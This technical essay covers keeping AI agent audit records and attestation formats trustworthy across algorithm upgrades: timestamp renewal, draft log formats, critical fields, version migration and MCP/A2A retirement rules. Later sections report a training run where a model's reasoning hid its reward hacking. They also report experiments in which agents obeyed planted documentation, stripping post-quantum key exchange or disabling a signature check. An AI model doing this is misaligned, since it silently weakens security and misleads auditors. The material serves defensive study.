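An auditor checking the record of a purchase made eight years earlier can't request a fresh attestation, as a client could from a running machine. The agent stopped running long ago and the company behind it may have closed, so there is no one to negotiate a version with. Raising the minimum accepted version doesn't help, because it would reject every genuine old record along with the forged ones.

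An attacker also has much more time to forge an audit record than a login token. He must break a login token's algorithm while verifiers still accept it, but he can wait until somebody publishes an attack on the audit record's algorithm, then write a new record and give it an old date.

### The withdrawal of SHA-1 certificates

A website's certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a domain name. The authority signs a hash of the certificate, and for many years most authorities used SHA-1. An attacker who could construct two certificates with the same SHA-1 hash could ask an authority to sign the harmless one, then copy its signature onto the other.

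| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Researchers announce a way to find SHA-1 collisions faster than by brute force |
| November 2013 | Microsoft announces that Windows will stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017 |
| September 2014 | Google announces that Chrome will start warning about long-lived SHA-1 certificates |
| 1 January 2016 | Certificate authorities have to stop issuing them |
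| January 2017 | Chrome 56 refuses them |
| 23 February 2017 | Researchers publish two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash |
| May 2017 | Microsoft's browsers refuse them |

Chrome acted 12 years after the first warning and about four weeks before the published collision. Microsoft's browsers acted about 11 weeks after it. Devices that nobody could easily update caused part of the delay. In February 2016, after the deadline for new certificates, Mozilla let Symantec issue a few more to the payment company Worldpay, which had thousands of card terminals that couldn't use anything newer.

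The late withdrawal of MD5, SHA-1's predecessor, left systems open to forgery. In 2008, four years after the first published collisions, a team used an MD5 collision to create a false certificate authority. In 2012, investigators found that the Flame spyware carried a forged Microsoft signature made with the same kind of attack.

Website owners could solve the SHA-1 problem by getting new certificates, but nobody can similarly replace a record of something an agent did in 2026, especially if the original signer is now a party to a dispute about it. An archive needs something closer to Microsoft's rule for downloaded programs, under which Windows would still accept a SHA-1 signature if a trusted timestamp showed that the developer had signed the program before 2016.

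That rule works because a collision attacker has to construct both documents before anyone signs. He can't use a collision found in 2017 to change a program signed in 2010. An attack on the signature algorithm is worse, because the attacker can sign anything with any date. In both cases, the auditor needs independent evidence of when the signature was made.

### Timestamps, renewal and linked logs

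A timestamp authority receives only a document's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. The timestamp proves that the document existed by that time, provided the authority was honest and its signature and hash algorithms were sound.

Those algorithms also age. RFC 4998, which the IETF published in 2007, describes how an archive can renew its timestamps before that happens. If the authority's signature algorithm is weakening, the archive gets a new timestamp over the old one, without touching the documents. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to read every document again. With the new hash function *H*, it computes

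*h* = *H*(*H*(document) + *H*(all earlier timestamps)),

where + joins two values end to end, and gets a timestamp over *h*.

The first kind of renewal takes much less work. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agent logs, gives figures for a busy agent that writes 10,000 records a day. One timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so separate requests for every record would take 8 to 33 minutes a day. An archive can instead combine the day's hashes in pairs, repeat this with the results until one hash remains, and get a timestamp for that hash. Proving that the timestamp covers a particular record then takes only 14 other hashes (448 bytes with SHA-256).

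After four years, the archive has 1,461 daily timestamps. If the signature algorithm becomes weak, the archive can renew them by hashing the timestamps and making a single request. If the hash function becomes weak, it must also read the records themselves, which total between 14 and 29 gigabytes by Sharif's storage estimates. A computer can easily read that much, but only if the records are still complete and readable.

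A hash-linked log protects the order of events. In Sharif's format, each record includes the hash of the previous one, computed over a standard form of its JSON:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(standard form of record *N* − 1)

If someone edits record 4, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 5. But someone who controls the whole log can edit record 4 and recompute every later hash, and no later record holds a hash of the last one. The operator therefore has to give a hash of the log to an outsider, such as a timestamp authority or a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list that issues signed receipts.

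### A record signed in 2026 and disputed in 2034

Suppose a company's gateway records in March 2026 that a user approved a £500 payment by an agent. In 2034, the user says the record is forged. The dates of the future attacks are invented.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2026 | The gateway signs the record with ECDSA P-256. The same day, an authority timestamps the record and its signature, using RSA. |
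| 2030 | The archive gets a second timestamp, signed with ML-DSA, over the first |
| 2031 | Researchers break P-256 |
| 2033 | Researchers break RSA |
| 2034 | The user disputes the record |

The gateway's signature now proves nothing by itself, because anyone could have made it after 2031. The auditor therefore starts from the second timestamp, which is signed with ML-DSA. ML-DSA is still sound, so this timestamp is genuine and the first one existed in 2030. Nobody could forge RSA signatures in 2030, so the first timestamp is also genuine, and the record and its signature existed in March 2026. Nobody could forge P-256 signatures then, so the signature was made with the gateway's key.

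Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the dates of the two timestamps. Let *b*₀ be the date when someone could first forge the gateway's signature, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the corresponding dates for the timestamps. The evidence holds if

*t*₁ < *b*₀, *t*₂ < *b*₁ and 2034 < *b*₂.

The hash functions must meet the same conditions. If the archive had waited until 2033 to renew, after the attack on RSA, the second condition would have failed, and the auditor couldn't have told the genuine record from a forgery.

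These dates depend on when an attacker could first use a weakness, not on when researchers published it. The undisclosed findings of December 2026 show how hard it is to know when an attack became possible. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected, an auditor in 2034 would have to ask whether anybody else knew of the weakness in March 2026. Using two timestamp authorities with unrelated algorithms would reduce the damage if the auditor guessed wrong about the timestamps, but not if the auditor guessed wrong about the gateway's own signature.

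The archive must also save whatever the auditor needs to check the signature, including the gateway's certificate, evidence that nobody had revoked it, and software that can read the 2026 format. Engineers call this long-term validation. The record may not last that long. Sharif recommends keeping logs from high-risk systems for 12 months and logs from other systems for six, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping their conversation records for at least 12 months. An operator could follow either recommendation and delete the record by spring 2027.

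Even a perfect chain of timestamps proves only that the gateway signed this record in 2026, not that the user had approved the payment.

### The drafts for agent records

Several people proposed formats for such records in 2026. Birkholz and colleagues keep the conversation itself, while Sharif keeps mostly hashes.

| | Birkholz and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Messages, tool inputs and outputs, visible reasoning, system events | Type and outcome of each action, with hashes of inputs, outputs and reasoning |
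| What the signature covers | A whole conversation, or part of one up to a checkpoint | One record (optional) |
| Signature algorithm | A field in the header can name it | ECDSA P-256 only, with no identifier |
| Format version | In every record | None |
| Independent evidence of time | Optional receipt from a transparency log | Optional timestamp |
| Extensions | Extra fields in almost every structure | Registered action types and outcomes, and extra fields in the details of an action |

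Sharif's example has six records for a £500 transfer. They cover the start of the session, a call to a sanctions-screening tool, its reply, the decision to approve, the transfer and the end of the session, all within 1.21 seconds.

Keeping only hashes in the log protects privacy, but an auditor then needs to get the original data from somewhere else to learn what the agent read or wrote. If SHA-256 weakens, that data needs its own renewal, because renewing the log protects the hashes but not the files they were computed from.

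Sharif's format would be hard to upgrade because its records don't include a format version. The version of 19 August added a compulsory field, "record_phase", which shows whether the record was written before, during or after the action. If a record lacks this field, software can't tell whether it is a correct record in the March version or an incorrect one in the August version. Similarly, after a change of signature algorithm, a reader might have to guess the algorithm from the signature's length.

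The August version also recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records and sign them with its own key. But the steps for checking a log still use the agent's key, so software that followed them literally would reject the independently signed records, which are better evidence. Another draft filed with the IETF, AGTP-LOG, avoids the ambiguity by having the platform that runs the log sign every entry.

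Privacy law can also require an operator to erase a record from the middle of a linked log, which would break the link to the next record. Under Sharif's draft, the operator replaces the erased record with a notice containing its old hash, so the next record still has something to match. The notice also keeps the old signature, but nobody can check it once the content is gone. Someone who could edit the log could replace a record they wanted to hide with a false deletion notice, copying the hash from the record that follows. This attack is an inference from the draft's rules. A separate signature on each notice would prevent it unless the attacker also had the signing key.

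Birkholz and colleagues point out that the timestamps in their record format are the signer's own claims. If someone steals a signing key, readers should reject records signed after the theft, but the thief can backdate them. The rule works only with independent evidence of when a record was signed, which the format leaves optional.

An auditor may have to read several of these formats. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a third, a compressed archive that relies on a hash chain and Ed25519 signatures. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes connecting audit records with attestation and transparency receipts. According to IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, supporters have also asked for a session that could lead to a working group.

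### Ignoring or rejecting unknown fields

Suppose a payment format gains a new field, "may not delegate", in 2027. A user's wallet adds the field to a mandate for one shopping agent, but that agent passes the mandate to a second agent. A merchant still using software from 2026 doesn't recognise the field.

Software that ignores unknown fields lets the second agent buy. Rejecting unknown fields blocks that agent, but it also blocks the first agent, which was allowed to buy, and even a customer whose wallet had added a harmless field, such as a preferred language.

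Two older formats let the writer decide field by field. Extensions in X.509, the format for website certificates, each have a "critical" flag. Software that doesn't recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate, but it may ignore an unknown extension without the flag. In a JSON Web Signature, the header can contain a list named "crit", which names the header fields that the reader must understand. The wallet could write:

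`{"alg":"ES256", "crit":["no_delegation"], "no_delegation":true}`

| How the wallet adds the restriction | Merchant with old software | Merchant with new software |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary field | Accepts both agents | Accepts only the first agent |
| Critical field | Refuses both agents | Accepts only the first agent |
| Critical field, but the software doesn't check "crit" | Accepts both agents | Not applicable |

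The "crit" list covers only fields in the header. JWT readers normally ignore unknown claims in the payload, so a restriction placed there needs a matching critical field in the header. AP2 counts an unknown constraint as failed, so the wallet doesn't need to mark constraints as critical. Designers could combine these ideas by putting all restrictions in one part of a message, where readers reject anything unknown, and all optional fields in another, where readers ignore anything unknown.

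Software sometimes ignores the marks. In September 2025, the developers of Authlib, a popular Python library, fixed a flaw that made it accept signed tokens with critical fields it didn't recognise. For ten years, the JWS standard had required software to reject such tokens. Most tokens have no "crit" list, so a library with this flaw can work normally for years, much like the TLS servers that failed only when a client offered a new version. Developers can detect the flaw by checking whether the library rejects a test token with a made-up critical field.

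Writers sometimes leave the mark off to avoid breaking old readers. For example, the X.509 standard for the internet requires certificate authorities to mark name constraints, which limit the domains an authority may vouch for, as critical. Some widely used software didn't support the constraints, so the industry's rules allowed authorities to leave them non-critical. Certificates then worked everywhere, but the software that didn't support the constraints didn't enforce them.

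A format needs a way to mark fields as critical from its first version, because software written before the mark existed will ignore it. Birkholz and colleagues sign with COSE, a binary counterpart of JWS that has its own list of critical header fields, but the body of their record has no such list. A vendor that adds a restriction to the body therefore can't make anyone notice it. Accepting unknown fields also hides spelling mistakes, since a misspelt optional field looks like a valid extension.

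When an auditor's software rejects a stored record because of an unknown critical field, it should keep the record and report that it can't be interpreted. Otherwise, an operator could get rid of evidence by adding a critical field that nobody understands.

### When a field keeps its form but changes its meaning

A version number or a critical flag warns the reader only when somebody knows that the format has changed. The meaning of a field can also change while its name and type stay the same.

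The format by Birkholz and colleagues allows times to be written as whole numbers. The February draft described these as seconds since 1970 in one passage and as milliseconds in another. The number 1,790,000,000 means 21 September 2026 in seconds but 21 January 1970 in milliseconds. A signature over the number is valid under either reading, though an auditor would probably notice a purchase dated 1970. In August, Birkholz and colleagues changed the text to milliseconds throughout but did not change the schema.

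Sharif's "outcome" field is more dangerous. The August draft still defines "success" as an action finishing as intended, but in a record written before the action, "success" means only that the system authorised it. An older reader that ignores "record_phase" would count an authorised payment as completed, even if it later failed. "record_phase" should therefore be marked critical, but the format has no way to do this.

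Sometimes a field's name goes out of date but its meaning stays the same. Another draft filed with the IETF renamed a component called the "kernel" but kept the field name "kernel_signature" so that existing software would still work. The old name may confuse people, but software that already supports the field will still interpret it correctly.

### Written reasoning that told a reader less

The most troubling change of meaning happens without anyone editing the format. Agent records may include the AI model's written reasoning, which auditors read to learn why an agent acted as it did, and training can change how much that reasoning reveals.

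Google gave an example in October 2026. As Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a training run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

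| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 in a batch of tasks at the start and 1,260 by the end. It mentioned 888 of them in its reasoning at the start and 801 by the end. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have counted about 10% fewer shortcuts, although the model had taken 26% more. An auditor who searched for telltale words would have seen an even larger false improvement.

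The passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* describes a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. However, the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't show how much the reasoning of released models omits.

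Model design could have a similar effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. If more of the work happens outside the text, a record of the text shows less of how the model reached its answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the institute's tests show that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

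In Google's run, a reasoning entry from the end of training would have had the same structure, fields and version number as one from the beginning, and its signature would have been valid. The auditor could not have detected a change in meaning from any of the usual tools for managing a format.

### Recording how the contents were produced

Judging from the Google case and the drafts, adding a field that states whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning would not fully solve this problem. The penalty in Google's run was accidental, so a developer who filled in the field before discovering the mistake would have written "no" in good faith, and nobody could correct the records already signed.

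A better design would let people attach later discoveries to old records. Each record should identify the exact model, so that the developer can later publish a signed notice covering every record from that model. Birkholz and colleagues require a model name but leave its form to the provider. Their example "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" includes a date, but "gemini-2.0-flash" does not. Sharif makes the model's name optional. A hash of the model's weights, which some attestation drafts include, would identify the model more precisely. The auditor would keep the notices in a separate table, much as a verifier keeps its own table of keys.

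The record should also state whether the reasoning is the model's original text, a summary or a translation from another format. Birkholz and colleagues allow a provider to include only encrypted reasoning, which makes an audit depend on the provider's help. They also note that the recording tool's version affects how it converts a vendor's data, but they make both the tool's entry and its version number optional. If an auditor found that version 1.2 dropped some tool errors, they would need the version number to know which records to distrust.

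These labels are still claims by whoever writes them. In Sharif's example, a sanctions check is marked as recorded before execution, but the record also includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could know until it had finished. This is probably a slip, but checking the signature would not reveal it. A timestamp obtained before the action would show that the record came first.

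Google found the hidden shortcuts because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. An auditor needs to be able to make the same comparison, so a record should keep tool calls, results and final outputs alongside the reasoning. A log in Sharif's format contains only hashes of most of this material, so an auditor couldn't make the comparison without the original data.

More detail also creates risks. Birkholz and colleagues warn that exact software versions help attackers find known weaknesses, and that prompts and tool results may contain passwords or personal data. An operator could encrypt the sensitive parts and give auditors the key, but the encryption would have to stay secure and the key would have to remain available for as long as the record matters.

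## Carrying out an upgrade and checking that it took effect

An archive has to keep reading version 1 for as long as its records matter. A merchant dealing with live agents can stop accepting version 1, but has to decide when, and for which agents.

### A migration with 100 issuers left

In a hypothetical migration, a thousand issuers sign attestation tokens for shopping agents, and each merchant checks the tokens itself. Every issuer started on version 1 of the format, and 900 have since moved to version 2. An attacker can now forge version 1 signatures but not version 2 signatures.

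| Merchant's rule | Issuers the attacker can impersonate | Honest issuers the merchant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either version from anyone | 1,000 | 0 |
| Keep a minimum version for each issuer | 100 | 0 |
| Accept only version 2 | 0 | 100 |

Under the first rule, the 900 issuers that upgraded are still unprotected at this merchant, because the attacker can forge a version 1 token in any issuer's name. Under the second, the merchant's table lists a minimum version beside each issuer's keys, so the merchant rejects any version 1 token in an upgraded issuer's name. The other 100 issuers stay exposed for as long as the merchant accepts their version 1 tokens to keep their business.

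If *m(i)* is the merchant's minimum for issuer *i*, then

exposed issuers = number of issuers with *m(i)* = 1.

This number depends on the merchant's table, not on what the issuers have done. If 20 issuers upgrade each week and the merchant takes three weeks to record an upgrade, about 60 upgraded issuers are exposed at any time. New issuers should start with a minimum of 2, or they could join the group still on version 1 as fast as existing issuers leave it.

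When the merchant should refuse the last 100 depends on their share of its sales. If they account for 2%, the merchant can close the gap at a cost of 2% of sales. Until it refuses them, it could accept version 1 only for small purchases.

### The order of the steps

1. Merchants install software that reads both versions.
2. Issuers start signing version 2.
3. As each issuer finishes, merchants raise its minimum to 2.
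4. Merchants set a date after which they will refuse version 1 from everyone.
5. Developers remove the version 1 code.

If issuers start signing version 2 before merchants can read it, merchants will refuse tokens from the first issuers to upgrade, and the other issuers will have a good reason to wait. Removal happens in the opposite order, so issuers stop signing version 1 before merchants stop accepting it.

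An issuer with many servers has finished upgrading only when every server has moved to the new version and the last version 1 token has expired. If tokens last 24 hours, merchants should wait a day after the last server moves before raising the minimum version they accept.

Some of the 100 remaining issuers will have missed every notice about the end date. A few weeks before that date, a merchant could refuse version 1 for an hour, so that those issuers discover the problem while it is still easy to undo.

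The last step matters because unused code can still be attacked, as the FREAK attack showed. Auditors will still need to read version 1 records, but they can use a separate program that cannot approve purchases.

These steps work only if somebody knows who still uses version 1. Companies moving to MCP's July revision have to compile a list of their connectors, and the Agentic AI Foundation suggests turning it into a permanent register that records each connector's lifecycle state.

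### How a merchant learns each issuer's minimum

A merchant can telephone ten issuers, but it needs an automatic method for a thousand. The obvious one is to record the newest version each issuer has used and refuse any older version that issuer uses later.

In a 2024 Educated Guesswork blog post, *How to manage a quantum computing emergency*, Rescorla considered this idea for websites and concluded that it would cause many failures. A site may switch on post-quantum certificates, run into trouble and switch them off. It may upgrade its servers gradually, or use two hosting companies with different settings. In each case, a browser could see the new certificate on one visit and the old one on the next, with no attacker involved.

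Rescorla proposes that the site tell browsers when to start requiring the upgrade. Websites already do this for encryption itself, using a header called HSTS to tell browsers to use only encrypted connections to that site for a stated time.

Sheffer and Reddy (2026), in *PQC Continuity*, a draft filed with the IETF, propose the same arrangement for post-quantum certificates:

1. During a TLS handshake, the server promises to keep using post-quantum certificates for a stated number of seconds.
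2. The client stores the promise once the handshake succeeds.
3. Until the promise expires, the client refuses older certificates from that server.
4. Later handshakes can extend the promise. The client should ignore a shorter period, unless it is zero.
5. A period of zero cancels the promise.

An attacker who can forge only the older certificates can't cancel a stored promise, because the client will reject the forged certificate. The server's owner can cancel it, but only clients that reconnect will receive the cancellation. The others enforce the promise until it expires, so Sheffer and Reddy advise owners to start with short periods, such as a day. Owners commonly set HSTS periods to a year.

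An attestation issuer could make a similar promise inside its version 2 tokens. For example, a token might state that the issuer will use version 2 or later until March 2028. After reading it, the merchant would raise the minimum version it accepts from that issuer. The token's signature would stop anyone from altering the date. This extends Sheffer and Reddy's idea, which covers only TLS servers.

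### First contact and old copies of the list

A promise protects only clients that have received it. An attacker who controls a client's first connection to a server can impersonate the server with a forged older certificate and leave out the promise. The client is safe once it reaches the real server, but by then it may have sent the attacker a password or a payment. Sheffer and Reddy called their proposal "a mitigation, not a complete fix" in slides for an IETF meeting.

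Browsers reduce this problem for HSTS by shipping with a list of sites. In 2024 the list had about 160,000 entries, according to Educated Guesswork, while one certificate authority was serving more than 100 million registered domains. A complete list for post-quantum certificates might have tens of millions of entries. A list of 1,000 attestation issuers would fit in a small file, so merchants could have every issuer's minimum before their first sale. Agents that constantly meet unfamiliar agents are closer to the browser's situation, where a complete list would be very long.

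Somebody has to publish the list, and it needs protection from rollback. Suppose the January list gives issuer 417 a minimum of 1, and the June list raises it to 2. Both have valid signatures, so an attacker who can intercept the merchant's request for updates can send the January list instead. The merchant can prevent this by storing the number of the newest list it has seen and refusing any list with a lower number, much as machines reject old firmware.

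The attacker could also block the June list and send nothing in its place, so each list should have an expiry date, after which the merchant refuses version 1 from everyone until it gets a new list. Agents with version 2 tokens would not be affected. The publisher must sign the list with an algorithm at least as strong as the one in version 2, since anyone who could forge the list could set every minimum back to 1.

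Rollback can also happen by accident. A merchant that restores a server from last month's backup restores last month's minimums too.

### Retirement rules in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no formal retirement policy until 2026. Its maintainers handled each case separately. For example, they added request batching in March 2025 and removed it without warning less than three months later. According to the proposal for the new policy, companies with large MCP deployments complained at a March 2026 meeting in New York that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

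Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* requires a feature to remain "Deprecated" for at least 12 months before the maintainers may remove it. "Deprecated" here means that removal is planned, a stronger meaning than in Madden's draft for JOSE. The period starts when the maintainers publish the revision that deprecates the feature, and they can remove it no earlier than the first revision after the period ends. If they deprecated a feature on 28 July 2026 and published later revisions in March and September 2027, they could remove it in September at the earliest, about 14 months after deprecating it.

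The maintainers chose 12 months because it covers at least two of the six-month release cycles they had discussed, one for library developers to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it. They were reluctant to promise a longer period because the field moves so fast. The 12 months are a minimum, and a feature can stay deprecated for years. Zuplo, an API gateway company, notes in its glossary that MCP has not yet removed any feature under the policy.

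The policy's 12 months apply to individual features, although SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) described them as a window for "legacy versions". The policy sets no deadline for anyone to stop accepting an old version. Zuplo points out that the July revision deleted sessions and the "initialize" handshake without deprecating them first. Removing a feature from the specification also doesn't oblige library developers to remove it from their code.

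MCP's main official libraries must mark deprecated features and should print a warning when a program uses one. If a library supports only the latest revision, a developer who updates rarely could miss the warning by going from a release before the deprecation to one after the removal. Developers who don't use an official library learn of a deprecation only if they read the change log. The maintainers have no shared data on which features people use. Model Context Protocol lists all three as open problems.

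According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, developers should not remove a deprecated name before the next major version after its replacement appears. If the replacement appears in version 1.1, the old name should remain until at least 2.0. Because this period depends on versions rather than dates, users can't tell in advance how long they have.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* describes a test of A2A's Python library with six combinations of clients and servers using versions 0.3 and 1.0. The only failure was between a 0.3 client and a 1.0 server with its compatibility setting off, which is the default. The client couldn't find the server's web address because version 1.0 had moved it to a different place on the agent card. A 1.0 client connected to a 0.3 server without any special setting because the library translated its messages into the older format. A company that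 turns off 0.3 on its servers may therefore still have clients that use it.

Stored cards can also delay a change. Google's Gemini Enterprise keeps its own copy of an agent's card, and someone must update that copy after the agent's owner changes the original. If the agent stopped accepting version 0.3 and nobody updated the copy, the platform would keep listing that version.

### Who may shorten the period

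In MCP, the Core Maintainers can approve a shorter period between deprecation and removal only if the feature has a vulnerability that can't be fixed without removing the feature, and that has a published security advisory or documented attacks. The period must still be at least 90 days, and the Lead Maintainers can veto the decision.

These conditions fit an ordinary software flaw better than a gradual weakening of an algorithm. Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 weakened the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA but gave no practical attack, so they would probably not have justified a shorter period for a feature that relied on either standard. If a practical attack appeared, 90 days could be far too long. But the limit applies only to the specification, and the owner of an MCP server can refuse a dangerous feature the same day.

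Governments can shorten deadlines only for those they have power over. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US federal deadline for completing the post-quantum transition from 2035 to 2030. New national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google set its own deadline of 2029, but none of these dates requires a merchant abroad to refuse an old mandate.

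In the invented migration, no central body needs emergency powers, because any merchant can raise a minimum alone. The per-issuer table shows the business the merchant would lose by doing so, which is that of the 100 remaining issuers. Lowering a minimum is more dangerous, because an attacker would want that. A merchant could let one employee raise a minimum but require two to lower one.

In an emergency, a merchant can also set different rules for different purchases. It might refuse version 1 for a £2,000 camera but accept it for a £3 recipe. Educated Guesswork similarly divides websites into those too sensitive to visit without a post-quantum certificate (such as a bank), those known to have one, and those where an older certificate is acceptable (such as a newspaper).

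### Agents that removed post-quantum protection

An upgrade can also be undone later, especially if AI agents maintain the servers. Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, tested this with SSH, the remote login protocol. One line in an SSH server's configuration lists the key exchange methods the server accepts. In Han's test, the first method listed was a hybrid of a post-quantum algorithm and X25519, and the second was X25519 alone.

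If an agent deletes the hybrid key exchange, the server still starts and customers still connect, so no failure alerts the owner. But an eavesdropper can record the customers' traffic and decrypt it later if a large quantum computer becomes available.

While working, each agent read a document with a compatibility note, which said that the post-quantum method caused connection failures with older clients and recommended a classical setting until the problem was fixed. The note didn't mention security or tell the agent to ignore its instructions. In the control trials, agents instead read a document of similar length and style with no recommendation. Han judged only the configuration each agent produced, not the agent's account of its work.

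| Model | Conditions | Trials in which the agent removed the protection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Compatibility note | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1 | Neutral document | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1 | Compatibility note and a policy prompt | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1 | Compatibility note, real configuration file | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compatibility note, with a prompt-injection detector | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Compatibility note | 0 of 30 |

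The agents edited a simulated configuration in every row except the fourth. GPT-5.1 gave similar results in two agent frameworks that Han did not write (39 of 40 and 20 of 20). The note also worked in all 40 trials when Han moved it from the document to a tool's description, so an attacker who controlled an MCP server would not need to plant a document.

The policy prompt listed forbidden changes. It blocked five ways of removing post-quantum protection in all 200 trials, but in 23 of 40 trials it failed to stop a harmful change to a key's lifetime that wasn't on the list. The prompt-injection detector missed the note every time because it looked like ordinary engineering advice. GPT-5.1 refused all 20 requests for the same change that openly told it to ignore its previous instructions.

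Han also measured how often agents removed the protection without an attacker. Given ordinary maintenance requests that didn't mention cryptography, they did so in 5 of 180 trials (2.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.2% to 6.3%). All five came from requests to simplify the configuration. In 9 of 20 trials, agents asked to support older clients added algorithms so old that the server wouldn't start, a mistake an owner would notice immediately.

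The rate was higher when the requested change was close to the security setting. In a separate test with nginx, a web server, agents had to change a timeout in the file that also contained the key exchange setting. They weakened the protection in 46 of 360 trials (13%), perhaps because some rewrote the whole file. A company could lose its protection this way without being attacked.

These rates may not apply to newer models, since GPT-5.1 is about a year old. The real-file trials used only one type of configuration, with 20 trials in each group. Han also did not measure how often such changes happen in practice.

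### Declared and delivered protection

Han calls the protection stated in a configuration file "declared" and the protection a connection actually gets "delivered". They can differ even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, two websites may share an nginx server, with post-quantum key exchange declared only for the second. The server chooses its key exchange settings before it reads which site a visitor requested, so it uses the default site's settings. If the default is the first site, visitors to the second get classical key exchange, even though nginx reports the configuration as valid.

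Han made 16 configuration changes to compare ways of catching such problems. Real connections from five kinds of client showed that six of the changes removed post-quantum protection from at least one client and the other ten were harmless.

| Check | Harmful changes found |
|---|---|
| Read the edited file | 2 of 6 |
| Read the full configuration the server reports using | 4 of 6 |
| Connect with a client designed to test for post-quantum support | 5 of 6 |
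| Connect with a standard client | 6 of 6 |

The full configuration includes settings from other files that don't appear in the edited file. But the check found the shared-server problem only if the person who wrote the check knew how nginx chooses between the two sites. The test with the special client didn't detect a change that moved the post-quantum method from first to second place, because that client could still use the method. Standard clients, which accepted both methods, got the classical one.

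A standard client isn't always the best choice either. SSH software uses two families of post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM and NTRU Prime, and some clients support only one. Han started with a server that offered both and withdrew each in turn.

| Change to the server | OpenSSH 9.6 | Go's SSH client | OpenSSH 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw ML-KEM | Protected | Loses protection | Protected |
| Withdraw NTRU Prime | Loses protection | Protected | Protected |

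An administrator would probably test with the newest client, OpenSSH 10.5, but it supports both families, so the test would reveal neither change. Testing requires at least two clients, and Han found a case where two clients with the same capabilities got different results. This finding applies only to SSH, because TLS clients may all use the same hybrid.

Automated scanners did no better when judged by their summary results. Han tried seven configurations that removed the protection, and none changed any of the scanners' five grades, scores or exit codes. The scanner testssl.sh rated a web server A+ both with and without the protection. Its detailed report did show the loss, but a company that automatically approves anything graded A+ would not check that report.

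Han's tool, pqgate, starts a server with the old configuration and then with the new one, and compares the connections that chosen clients get each time. The check took a median of 5.4 seconds, which is practical before a release but annoying if it runs every time someone saves a change. It raised no false alarms on ten harmless changes. Han also tried to measure the false alarm rate on real changes, but reported no rate because only 30 were usable and the planned minimum was 100. Nobody has tested whether an agent could evade the tool.

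### Signature checks that no longer stopped anything

Another of Han's experiments comes closer to oversight formats, because the agents edited a program that downloaded a software release, checked its signature and installed it. Each agent had to add a timeout and a line of logging. In some trials, a paragraph in the project's documentation described the signature check as unreliable or unnecessary.

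| Model | What the agent read | Trials in which the check stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | The check is "flaky" | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | The check is "redundant" | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | Neutral documentation | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | The program really is failing and needs repair | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The check is "flaky" | 20 of 20 |

Han ran each edited program on two genuine releases and three bad ones, including one correctly signed with an attacker's key. A trial counted only if the genuine releases still installed and at least one bad one also installed.

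Agents that read that the signature check was "redundant" deleted it. Those that read that it was "flaky" left it in place but made the program ignore the result, so a search of the code would still find a signature check. Claude Sonnet 5, which had never removed the post-quantum protection, disabled the signature check every time. It mentioned the security consequence in 18 of its 20 reports, so a person who read them could have reversed the change.

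Han designed the repository and chose the wording after seeing that it worked, so the experiment shows that agents can make this mistake but doesn't measure how often they do. In a public collection of changes written by coding agents, Han found 9,659 files for building or releasing software. Only 23 mentioned a signature check, and no agent had removed or disabled one.

### Testing a merchant's minimum version

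Neither experiment involved mandates or attestation tokens, so the following is inferred. A merchant's settings may declare a minimum of version 2 while a forgotten payment server still accepts version 1. An agent might also lower the minimum after reading that version 2 tokens fail with older wallets. Honest customers would keep buying, and sales might even rise as agents from the last 100 issuers returned.

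The merchant can find out by sending test tokens to every server that takes payments:

| Test token | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Valid version 2 token from an upgraded issuer | Accept |
| Valid version 1 token from the same issuer | Refuse |
| Valid version 1 token from an issuer that hasn't upgraded | Accept until the end date |
| Version 2 token signed with an attacker's key | Refuse |

The second token must be correct except for its version. If it has also expired, a refusal doesn't show that the server checked the version. The first token detects a server that refuses everything. The merchant should use test issuers whose tokens can't buy anything, and repeat the tests after every change to the software, the settings or the list of minimums.

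AI agents can do much of the work of an upgrade, such as contacting issuers and preparing changes to the table. But they shouldn't be able to lower a minimum, edit the tests or approve the results by themselves. An agent that controlled all three could keep a test in place and ignore its result, as the agents in Han's experiment did with the signature check.
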